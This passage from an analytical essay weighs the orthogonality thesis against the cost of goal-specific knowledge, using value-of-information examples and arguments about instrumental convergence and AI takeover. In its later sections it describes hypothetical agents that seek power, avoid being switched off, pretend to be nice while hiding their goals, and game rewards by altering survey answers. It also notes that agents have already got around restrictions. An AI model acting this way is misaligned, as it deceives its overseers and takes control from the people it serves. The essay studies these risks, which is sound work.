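Almost any agent that acts in the physical world has reasons to learn to see depth, grip objects and use tools, whatever its goal. Only the remaining skills, such as a feel for molten glass, have to be learned for one particular goal. The need for them counts against the claim that a general world model serves every goal equally well, but not against strong orthogonality, because an agent paid to blow glass would need the same practice as one that valued glassblowing for its own sake.

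## Learning what a goal requires after the goal is set

Someone can decide to open a glassblowing studio before knowing how to blow glass, because the decision gives them a reason to learn. Defenders of orthogonality can make the same argument about most examples of missing knowledge.

### Science without curiosity

Arbital argues that a paperclip maximizer without curiosity would still study electromagnetism if doing so led to more paperclips. The argument assumes that the agent can estimate the effects of its actions at least as well as its critics can, so if a critic could work out that studying electromagnetism would produce more paperclips, the agent could too.

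This covers only neglect that a critic could point out in advance. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from If Anyone Builds It, considers the harder case of someone who digs up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds buried treasure. It replies that people's instincts about what to investigate come from past cases in which investigating proved useful, and that an agent could learn from the same cases without feeling curious. The agent might investigate strange noises every time, investigate discolored ground only when that takes little effort, and adjust the policy based on the results. This is a good reply for common goals, but a record of useful surprises shows what was useful to the people who kept it, so it is a weaker guide for an agent with a very unusual goal.

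An agent also has to choose which questions to study first, and Arbital relies on convergent subgoals to order them. These would explain why most agents rank electromagnetism highly, but not why any agent would study one stranger's tastes. An agent can rank all the questions using its own goal. A paperclip maximizer, for example, can rank each question by how many more paperclips it expects to make if it knows the answer.

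### What an experiment is worth before anyone runs it

The value of information is the expected return from the best decision an agent can make with the information, minus the expected return from the best decision it can make without it. van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006), in *Value of Information*, use the example of an investor with three options:

| Option | Market rises (50%) | Market stays flat (30%) | Market falls (20%) | Average |
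|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk stock | 1,500 | 100 | −1,000 | 580 |
| Low-risk stock | 1,000 | 200 | −100 | 540 |
| Savings account | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Without further information, the investor should buy the high-risk stock, for an expected return of 580. Suppose the investor can first ask an expert who always knows what the market will do, then buy the high-risk stock if the market will rise and use the savings account otherwise. The expected return becomes 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 500 = 1,000, so the advice is worth 420 before the investor hears it. The advice would be worth less if the expert were sometimes wrong, and nothing if it couldn't change the decision.

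An agent can do the same calculation in paperclips for any experiment it can think of, and run those that should gain more paperclips than they lose.

### Ignorance that an agent can't see

But suppose it has never occurred to the investor that the market might not rise. The investor then expects 1,500 from the high-risk stock with or without advice, and so values the expert's advice at nothing and won't pay for it, even though it is worth 420.

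Quiggin (2013), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, separates being unaware of a possibility from not knowing which possibility will occur. His example has two equally likely states of the world, such as a wet season and a dry season on a farm. A farmer who has never thought of dry seasons plants only a wet-season crop and harvests 100 tons or nothing, an average of 50. A farmer aware of both seasons might plant a mixture that yields 60 tons either way. With a perfect forecast, that farmer could harvest 100 tons every time. Awareness is then worth 10 tons and the forecast another 40. If the mixture yielded 90 tons, awareness would be worth 40 and the forecast 10. Quiggin proved that the two values always add up to the same total if the best possible harvest in each season stays the same.

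Awareness of a factor can be worth very little by itself when information about it is worth a great deal, but a farmer who lacks that awareness will never ask for a forecast. Similarly, an agent whose world model has no variable for a hidden valve won't seek information about the valve unless unexplained rewards reveal that something is missing.

### When an agent stops looking

An agent can also account correctly for what it doesn't know and still stop learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of an agent with two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second either never gives a reward or starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time and continues forever. The agent believes there is a 50 percent chance that the second button never gives a reward and a 25 percent chance that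 it does so from the start. It values reward at each step 10 percent less than the same reward one step earlier.

Pressing only the first button gives an average of 0.5. If the agent tries the second button once at the start and goes back to the first if that fails, it can expect

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

so the experiment is worthwhile. But if the agent presses the second button at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the button never pays rises to 102 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never presses it again, even if the button starts paying at step 101.

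Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable because unlimited exploration is dangerous. Some agents explore enough to guarantee that they will eventually act optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Cohen and colleagues proved that, unless such an agent can find nearly perfect rewards that last forever, it will keep trying everything until it is destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer reach anything that would destroy it.

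An agent's starting beliefs can stop it from experimenting. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its world. If AIXI starts with a strong enough belief that any departure from its routine would mean zero reward forever, it keeps to the routine unless the routine's expected reward becomes very low. While it does, its experience can't weaken the belief, because only a departure could disprove it. Such beliefs are artificial, and Leike and Hutter note that an added drive to explore would help. But their result shows that a goal and unlimited computing power don't guarantee that an agent will learn what the goal requires.

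An agent paid to pursue the same goal would stop at the same point if it had the same beliefs and discount rate. These examples therefore count against the claim about general world models, but not against strong orthogonality.

### Whether a curious agent would learn more

Just as calculation can make an agent stop too early, several standard rewards for curiosity can make it learn less, as Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) found in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* They imagined a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At startup, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display stays off, or skip the answer and keep a display that shows random digits and colors. An agent rewarded for surprising observations always chooses the display, although it already knows the rule that produces the digits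 and has nothing to learn from them. An agent rewarded for rarely seen observations makes the same choice if it is scored over at least 64 steps.

Other rewards are better at encouraging exploration. One is the total information an agent gains about which possible world it is in. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent doesn't discount later gains, this reward always favors better exploration. It is close to a value-of-information calculation, except that it treats all information as equally useful.

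The case for curiosity is stronger when an agent is bad at planning. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes research on the "optimal reward problem", in which an agent with limited reasoning does better at a task if its designers give it a reward different from the task's own. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) formally defines the aim as finding the substitute reward that brings the agent the most task reward over its lifetime. A limited paperclip maximizer might therefore make more paperclips if it also enjoyed novelty. But its designers, or the agent itself, could add that enjoyment for the sake of the paperclips, so this doesn't show that wanting paperclips is a handicap.

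AI agents don't always use what they find. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. In 97.5 percent of attempts at one set of everyday digital tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the full solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 percent. On a set of command-line tasks, it used the solution in 11 percent of attempts when it reasoned briefly and 37 percent when it reasoned at length. Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, but the effect of longer reasoning suggests that the agents often failed to think about what they had seen. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models intended to explore but mostly chose options close to ones they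 had already tried.

These results may be weak evidence about the strongest current systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests how efficiently an agent can work out the rules and goals of an unfamiliar environment. The score on each level is the square of the agent's efficiency relative to a human baseline, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent. A high score would be good evidence that an AI can learn much of what a new goal requires after it encounters the goal, at least where it can try things quickly and safely.

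### Twenty years of study

Suppose a goal requires 20 years of study, after which the agent gets a steady return every year. If the agent cares equally about each of the next 1,000 years, it loses 20 years of returns, or 2 percent.

Now suppose that the agent has no end date but discounts the future at a rate r of 5 percent a year, so that a return t years away counts for only e^(−rt) as much as one today. A return that begins at once is worth 1/r in total, and one that begins after L years is worth e^(−rL)/r. The agent therefore loses the fraction

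1 − e^(−rL) = 1 − e^(−0.05 × 20) ≈ 0.63,

or about 63 percent. At a discount rate of 1 percent, it would lose 18 percent.

Discounting also affects whether the agent studies at all. If it could get 40 percent of the full return each year by acting immediately on a rough guess, an agent that discounts at 5 percent would act immediately, because studying first leaves only 37 percent. The patient agent would study first and keep 98 percent. It is therefore safe to predict that an agent will learn what it needs only if it cares enough about the distant future or the goal takes little time to learn about.

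*If Anyone Builds It* describes an extremely patient superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It spends a million years and a whole galaxy trying different kinds, then turns its other galaxies into the best one. If it has a billion galaxies and doesn't discount the future, the search sacrifices very little value. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, everything after the first 200 years would make up less than a twenty-thousandth of the total value, so it would settle for a decent cheesecake almost immediately.

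### A rival that needs no study

An agent that studies before acting can lose resources to competitors, even if it doesn't discount the future at all. Suppose two agents want the same 100 mining sites, and each can claim two a year. If they start together, they get 50 each. If one studies for 20 years first, the other claims 40 sites in the meantime and they split the remaining 60. The late agent gets 30 sites, 40 percent fewer than if it had started with the other. If each agent could claim five sites a year, no sites would be left after the 20 years. The late agent can avoid much of this loss if it can claim sites first and study afterwards.

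*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* imagines a paperclip maximizer competing with a rival that values intelligence for its own sake. The essay accepts that the maximizer can do science "for now", but points out that this doesn't show it would win. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* replies that any competent agent already has to coordinate long chains of subgoals. Building an interstellar probe takes nearly the same thought whether the agent wants the resources for paperclips or wants to hoard them. Even if the paperclip maximizer needed 5 percent more computation to keep its plans consistent with its goal, it could use that much more. This is convincing for work that both agents have to do anyway, but it doesn't cover an agent that must spend 20 years on a subject its rival can ignore.

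Paul Christiano used a toy model to estimate how much a small handicap would lower a project's chance of winning a race. In the model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two in either direction. A project with a 5 percent handicap wins about 48 percent of the time, one that is half as productive wins about 24 percent of the time, and one that is 37 percent as productive wins about 15 percent of the time. Christiano added that a handicap matters more in a longer race, where luck averages out, and in a race with more competitors.

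### How efficient an agent has to be

Christiano offered this model while discussing with Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital how efficient a paperclip maximizer must be for the orthogonality thesis to count as true. Yudkowsky set the threshold at 95 percent efficiency, while Christiano's threshold approached 100 percent as systems became more sophisticated. Yudkowsky was 99 percent confident in the thesis. Christiano thought that was far too confident even if the threshold were 50 percent, although he would then call the thesis "very likely" true.

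They disagreed less about the consequences. Christiano called a 5 percent loss "regrettable but certainly not catastrophic". He preferred the stricter standard partly because people can easily convince themselves that one approach is 10 percent as effective as another when it is only 0.0001 percent as effective.

Cognitive efficiency is how well an agent thinks with the resources it has, so an agent waiting for a 30-year experiment to finish could be perfectly efficient. To apply the thresholds to missing knowledge, one can instead compare an agent's return with what it would have achieved if it had known everything it needed from the start. The learning times below are only illustrative.

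| What the agent has to do first | Time | Return if it values 1,000 years equally | Return if it discounts at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn one stranger's tastes | 1 month | 99.99% | 99.6% |
| Master a new robot skill | 1 year | 99.9% | 95% |
| Test a drug | 4 years | 99.6% | 82% |
| Train a glassblower | 10 years | 99% | 61% |
| Study human aging | 30 years | 97% | 22% |

With a threshold of 95 percent, none of these is a counterexample for the patient agent, which falls short only if it must study for more than 50 years. For the agent that discounts, the drug, the glassblower and the aging study are all counterexamples at 95 percent, but only the aging study is at 50 percent.

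By Christiano's standard, the gap should disappear as agents become more capable. It probably would for a mathematical goal that requires only thought, because a faster thinker needs less time. It wouldn't for the aging study if people have to grow old before anyone can see the results, because greater intelligence can't shorten that wait. Even the patient agent's 97 percent therefore fails the standard.

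Controlling a hash of the universe is not a counterexample at any threshold, because no amount of study would help and there is no better-informed agent to compare with. Strong orthogonality also passes at every threshold, because an agent paid to pursue any goal in the table would need the same time to learn as an agent that had the goal itself.

The table also assumes that the agent knows what it has to find out. An agent that has never considered that its drug might cause harm after ten years won't plan a trial that long, and avoiding that delay will make its return look better than it is.

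## Whether the cost of special knowledge weakens arguments for catastrophic risk

An agent that needs decades of study before it can achieve its final goal could do a lot of harm in the meantime. A catastrophe here means that AI kills nearly everyone or permanently takes control of the world from people. Many arguments that AI could cause one are about what an agent would do while pursuing its goal, so they could be right even if the agent never achieved it.

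Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that an AI with a harmless goal won't necessarily be harmless, because it will tend to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. Bostrom added that most agents would have reasons to keep their final goals, become more intelligent and improve their technology. He concluded that even an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate anyone who might threaten it. For an agent that lacks special knowledge, the argument goes as follows:

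1. Most final goals favor the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining money, computing power and influence.
2. Achieving those subgoals takes only general knowledge.
3. An agent that doesn't yet know how to achieve its final goal still benefits from them.
4. An agent that is good enough at them could cause a catastrophe.
5. Therefore, an agent could cause a catastrophe without the special knowledge its final goal requires.

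If this argument is right, an agent that wants to know how many grains of sand are on Boracay could take over the Philippines before counting any. Critics have disputed each of the four premises.

### Means that suit most goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflates, that resources would be useful to most agents and that it would be rational for most agents to pursue them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and might well fail. Whether a pursuit is worth the time and the risk of failure depends on what an agent dislikes, and therefore on its goals.

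Gallow tested the second claim on an imaginary agent with random desires. The agent assigns a random value to each possible course of history, which includes the agent's own actions, so it may dislike gathering computers more than it likes anything it could do with them. In a single choice between two options, it is equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow found no general tendency for the agent to gather resources, protect itself or improve its abilities.

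Some tendencies do appear when one choice leads to another. Suppose the agent can keep its present desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make it choose A. There are three possible results, and if each is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, it will keep its desires two times out of three. It also tends to choose options that allow more choices later. If it can take only one of ten prizes, offered one per day, it will let the first one go nine times out of ten.

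But a tendency to choose options that lead to further choices can make an agent less likely to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it lives, face the same choice again. All else equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to choose roulette. The tendency to keep one's desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

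A defender of the first premise can reply that random desires are a poor model of the goals people worry about. An agent that wants to cure a disease, and doesn't care how, will usually find money useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* therefore considers agents that care only about final outcomes. It proves that such an agent can't do worse by choosing an option that includes everything another option offers. Survival is one such option, because a running agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a switched-off agent can do.

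An agent's choice is harder to predict when neither option includes the other. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two powers. The first lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. If the agent dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the others, it should choose the first power, because the second would leave a one in twelve chance of the outcome it dislikes. If it wants one outcome and cares about nothing else, it should choose the second, which gives it a 25 percent chance of success instead of 11 percent. Predicting which power the agent would prefer therefore requires knowing something about its goal.

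Other theorems try to get around this by counting goals. In a simplified version of a result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent can switch itself off or enter a room where it can settle into either of two states. If each of the three states is equally likely to be its favorite, it will avoid switching off two times out of three. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that engineers could replace the "off" state with a Dreamland, a large set of states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. With 98 such states, the same method implies that 98 percent of goals favor Dreamland. If that sounds absurd, then counting states isn't good evidence about what an agent would do. But the argument about survival doesn't count states, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

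In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues against the claim that nearly every agent would do better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, because someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Nearly every agent would do better with extreme resources than with none, but this is a much less worrying claim, because it implies danger only if an agent has to choose between those two.

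Bostrom had a partial answer to this. An agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check that it had really made 32, and keep checking as long as this didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. But even a slight preference for leaving things alone would eventually outweigh the benefit of another check.

But many goals that require special knowledge give an agent more reason to protect itself and acquire resources than buying gum does. An agent that wants to slow human aging, for example, has to pay for a 30-year study, keep operating until the results come in and still have the same goal when they do. It would probably learn more from ten studies than from one. So even if Gallow and Sharadin are right about goals in general, the first premise is quite plausible for many of the goals that looked like counterexamples to the claim about general world models.

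### Local knowledge and slow adoption

The second premise assumes that a clever enough agent can get power with what it already knows. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, describe a world in which this would be much harder. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and separate the invention of new methods from the development of products and their adoption, each of which happens at its own speed. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions, organizations and regulators limit its speed. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

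Suppose an agent wants to control which drugs a hospital buys. It would have to know who signs the orders, which of those people trust one another, what the purchasing software allows and what the auditors check. A general world model contains a lot about hospitals but probably not these details about a particular one. The agent would have to learn the equivalent details for the next hospital, and both hospitals would have to give it access. If most power depends on local knowledge and access in this way, a system could do extremely well on tests of ability and still have very little influence.

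This is a good objection to the second premise as stated. But the knowledge an agent needs to influence a hospital doesn't depend on its final goal. A paperclip maximizer would need the same facts as an agent that wanted to calculate pi. The premise is therefore easier to defend if it says that the common subgoals require no knowledge *specific to the final goal*. The need for local knowledge then slows down every ambitious agent, but by the argument from generic subgoals, the need for goal-specific knowledge still adds little further protection.

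Slow adoption could even make goal-specific knowledge matter less. If an agent needs 30 years to gain influence over enough organizations, it can run its 30-year study of aging at the same time and be ready to use its power as soon as it has it. An agent that seized power in a month would still have to wait almost 30 years for the study's results.

Some kinds of power also don't require organizations to adopt anything. An agent might copy itself, steal money or break into other computers. While working on ordinary tasks, AI agents have already gotten around restrictions and into systems they weren't supposed to reach. It's less clear how far an agent could get this way before people noticed and shut it down. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, and resilience would help against an agent with any goal.

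A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be true, but it isn't evidence against the essay's claims. The more important disagreement is whether past technologies are a good guide to one that can act on its own. An AI agent with a reason to gain power might look for ways around the rules that slow its adoption, which electricity could not do. But people who want power have always looked for ways around such rules, and institutions have stopped many of them.

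### An agent that doesn't know what to aim for

An agent may have reason to gather power before it knows what to do with it. Suppose that, of two outcomes A and B, one is worth 1 to the agent and the other −1, and it has no idea which is which. Doing nothing is worth 0. With little power, the agent has a 20 percent chance of producing the outcome it chooses, and with a lot of power it has a 90 percent chance. If it fails, neither outcome happens.

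If the agent will never find out which outcome is good, power is worthless to it, because it can only guess, and its guesses are worth 0 on average however powerful it is. But suppose it has a probability q of finding out later, and does nothing if it never finds out. Its expected value is then 0.9q with power and 0.2q without, so power is worth 0.7q. If trying to gain power lowers the agent's expected value by 0.1, perhaps because people might catch it and switch it off, the attempt is worthwhile whenever q is more than 1/7.

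Power may also help the agent get the missing knowledge. If the agent had to acquire a lot of money before it could run the necessary experiments, q might be 10 percent without power and 50 percent with it. The agent's expected value would then rise from 0.02 to 0.45, before subtracting any value lost in gaining power. This strongly supports the third premise when money and time could provide the missing knowledge.

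The argument fails for an agent that wants to control a hash of the universe, since nothing it could learn or do would improve its chances. It also fails for an agent whose goal has lost its meaning, if the agent has no way to decide what the goal should now refer to. The argument still applies to an agent that wants as much pleasure as possible. Even if that agent never learns which systems can feel, it can act on how likely each one is to feel, and more resources would help it do so.

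An agent may also depend on people who have the knowledge it lacks. Bostrom accepts that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. If a few doctors understand a disease better than the agent does, the agent has a reason to keep them alive and willing to help. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that taking power from people could reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

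This dependence protects most of us only weakly. The agent needs what the doctors know, so it has a reason to protect them and perhaps the people who feed them. It could force them to keep working for it, although unwilling experts may give less reliable advice. Once it has learned enough, it no longer needs them. Bostrom warns against relying on cooperation that lasts only while it suits an agent's other goals, since the agent's behavior could change as soon as its situation did.

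Acquiring the missing knowledge could itself cause the harm. Thorstad quotes an example from Stuart Russell in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads the whole medical literature within hours and thinks of millions of compounds that might work. It then gives every living person several kinds of tumor, because this is the fastest way to test the compounds. The system harms people to get experimental results that its vast general knowledge doesn't include.

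Thorstad doubts that an advanced AI would take its instructions so literally. He asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this one aim. It listed sensible research strategies and refused to infect anyone. This is good evidence that the model understood what people who ask for a cure want, but much weaker evidence about which plan an agent would choose if it searched through millions of plans for the fastest.

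### When each goal needs the missing knowledge

Goal-specific knowledge could prevent a catastrophe if an agent needed it before it could gain power. The table applies this test to six goals.

| Goal | What the agent lacks | Needed before it could gain power? | Does it need people for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle whether P equals NP | An idea, and perhaps a lot of computation | No | No |
| Slow human aging | The results of a 30-year study | No | Yes, as subjects |
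| Create as much pleasure as possible | Knowledge of which systems can feel | No | Perhaps, to report what they feel |
| Have vases made entirely by human hands | Glassblowers with enough skill | No | Yes, permanently |
| Give a stranger a dinner they will enjoy tonight | The stranger's tastes | Yes, because dinner is tonight | Yes, the stranger |
| Control a hash of the universe | Something no study could supply | Power wouldn't help | No |

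For the first four goals, the agent can get the missing knowledge or skill later, and power would help it do so. The agent that wants to slow aging should start its study at once, but it can seek money and influence while the study runs. The agent that wants handmade vases will always need glassblowers, but it doesn't need anyone else to govern them, and it would probably want more of the world's sand, fuel and workers used to make vases.

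The dinner is different because there's no time to gain power first. The goal is safe because it is modest and will soon be over, not because the agent lacks knowledge. An agent that already knew exactly what the stranger liked would have no more reason to take over the world before dinner. If the agent instead wanted the stranger to enjoy every dinner for the next fifty years, it would have time to learn the stranger's tastes and a reason to protect its food supply.

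Special knowledge could still matter early on if people would only trust an agent that had it. People give an AI money and access mostly because it is useful to them. If an AI glassblowing assistant keeps breaking vases, its owner will probably get rid of it long before it has any influence. But an agent's job doesn't have to match its final goal. Arbital lists "Pretend to be nice (for now)" among the strategies open to a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer. An agent that secretly wanted handmade vases could likewise earn people's trust by writing good software, which takes no skill with glass.

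The agent would have to be good at something people valued, and it would have to hide what it wanted, perhaps for years. Both are hard, but an obscure final goal doesn't make either much harder, except that an agent far from achieving its goal may have to keep up the pretense for longer.

### From some power to all of it

The fourth premise requires agents to seek power on an enormous scale. Thorstad points out that most people want more money, but they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, and fewer still want to rule the world. Showing that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe requires showing that many agents would want power so much, and care so little about its effects on us, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it.

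An agent could disempower humanity even if it disliked harming people. Suppose it considers disempowering humanity as bad as losing a billion paperclips. If it expects total power to yield more than a billion extra paperclips, it will seize power. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment rapid swamping, because a large enough amount of one thing outweighs everything else the agent cares about. He argues that nobody has shown that training is likely to produce it.

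Missing knowledge makes swamping only somewhat less likely. If the agent had just one chance in a thousand of ever learning to make paperclips, power would have to make a trillion paperclips possible, instead of a billion, for swamping to occur. That could prevent swamping in an agent with modest ambitions, but it makes little difference to one that wants as many paperclips as possible and thinks it could use the resources of other planets. The danger depends much more on whether a goal has an upper limit than on whether it is difficult to learn about.

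Whether the need for special knowledge weakens arguments for catastrophic risk also depends on how much power an agent could gain. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that most agents that maximize expected utility would be tempted by nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. The exceptions are agents that already expect to do very well without it, or that would have to give up too much to get it. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent may want, we can predict much less about what an agent will do from the usefulness of power. Bostrom made a similar concession about agents that compete with others of similar ability.

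Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from others, either. The same paper gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each of them has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. An agent that wants to study aging might need land, electricity and volunteers that people would prefer to use differently, and then it could easily gain power by taking it from us.

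Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection: arguments for catastrophic risk use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control requires general intelligence, which presumably includes the ability to step back from a problem and reconsider it. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon conclude that the two claims can't be premises of the same argument. They hold that at least one of the claims is false if "intelligence" has the same sense in both.

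The objection is strongest against anyone who assumes that a machine could question everything except its own goal. A system that could outwit every government could surely ask whether paperclips were worth making, and it could also keep making them. A chess player can likewise wonder during a game whether chess is a waste of time and still play to win. Haggstrom (2021) defends the standard argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and concludes that it survives the criticism.

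The argument from generic subgoals needs only instrumental intelligence that covers enough subjects, such as business, computers and people. Müller and Cannon might reply that this isn't enough to take control of the world, though they accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. The remaining dispute is about how much an agent skilled at ordinary means could achieve against people who are trying to stop it, and no definition of intelligence can settle that.

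A similar ambiguity affects the word "competent". An agent that can't tell a good vase from a bad one is incompetent at its final goal, but it may still be very good at making money. Someone who hears that AI is bad at pursuing unusual goals could wrongly conclude that an AI with an unusual goal would be harmless.

### If human values are the harder goals

Paul Christiano pointed out that if the need for special knowledge does make some goals much harder to pursue well, this would probably be bad news, because human values are more likely than paperclips to be among the harder goals. A simple device can count paperclips, but an agent that wants people to live well has to know what they feel, what they would consider fair and which of its own concepts correspond to the things they care about.

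Bostrom thinks simple goals are also easier to build. He wrote that it would be easier to create an AI that wanted to calculate pi than one with human-like values. Developers who aimed for human values might fail, and even if they succeeded, their AI could lose to one with a simpler goal.

The argument from generic subgoals suggests that if a paperclip maximizer can gain power first and learn what it needs later, so can an agent that wants people to flourish. It could start by acquiring money and computers, as its rival would, and then spend a century asking people what they want. Needing to learn about human values would then do little to reduce its chance of winning.

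But an agent with humane values can't use every means to gain power, just as Thorstad's scruples keep him from robbing banks. Suppose there are ten ways to take over an industry, each equally likely to be the quickest, and four of them would seriously wrong people. A paperclip maximizer could use any of the ten, while an agent that cares about people could use only six, so the maximizer would have a quicker method 40 percent of the time.

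It also has to know which four methods to avoid. In the table, the agents with open-ended goals could learn what they needed after they had gained power. An agent that wants to treat people well needs much of its special knowledge from the beginning, because it could otherwise do something terrible while gaining power, so the asymmetry is partly about timing. A paperclip maximizer needs to understand cruelty only to predict how people will react to it.

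The disadvantage may be small for two reasons. Language models have learned much ordinary moral knowledge from text, so an agent built from one would recognize most of the methods it should avoid. It could also ask people about the difficult cases, and they would have a reason to answer honestly and give it what it needed. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations control most of what an AI can do, this help could be more useful than four extra methods. A paperclip maximizer might get the same help by deception, but it would lose that help if anyone discovered the deception.

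The difficulty of human values could cause trouble even without a rival, because it gives developers a reason to train an agent on something easier to measure. Thorstad describes an agent rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Developers who want an AI to make people happy might reward it for high scores on a survey. An agent that came to want high scores would have a much easier goal than one that wanted people to be happy. The two might behave alike until the first found a way to change the survey answers.
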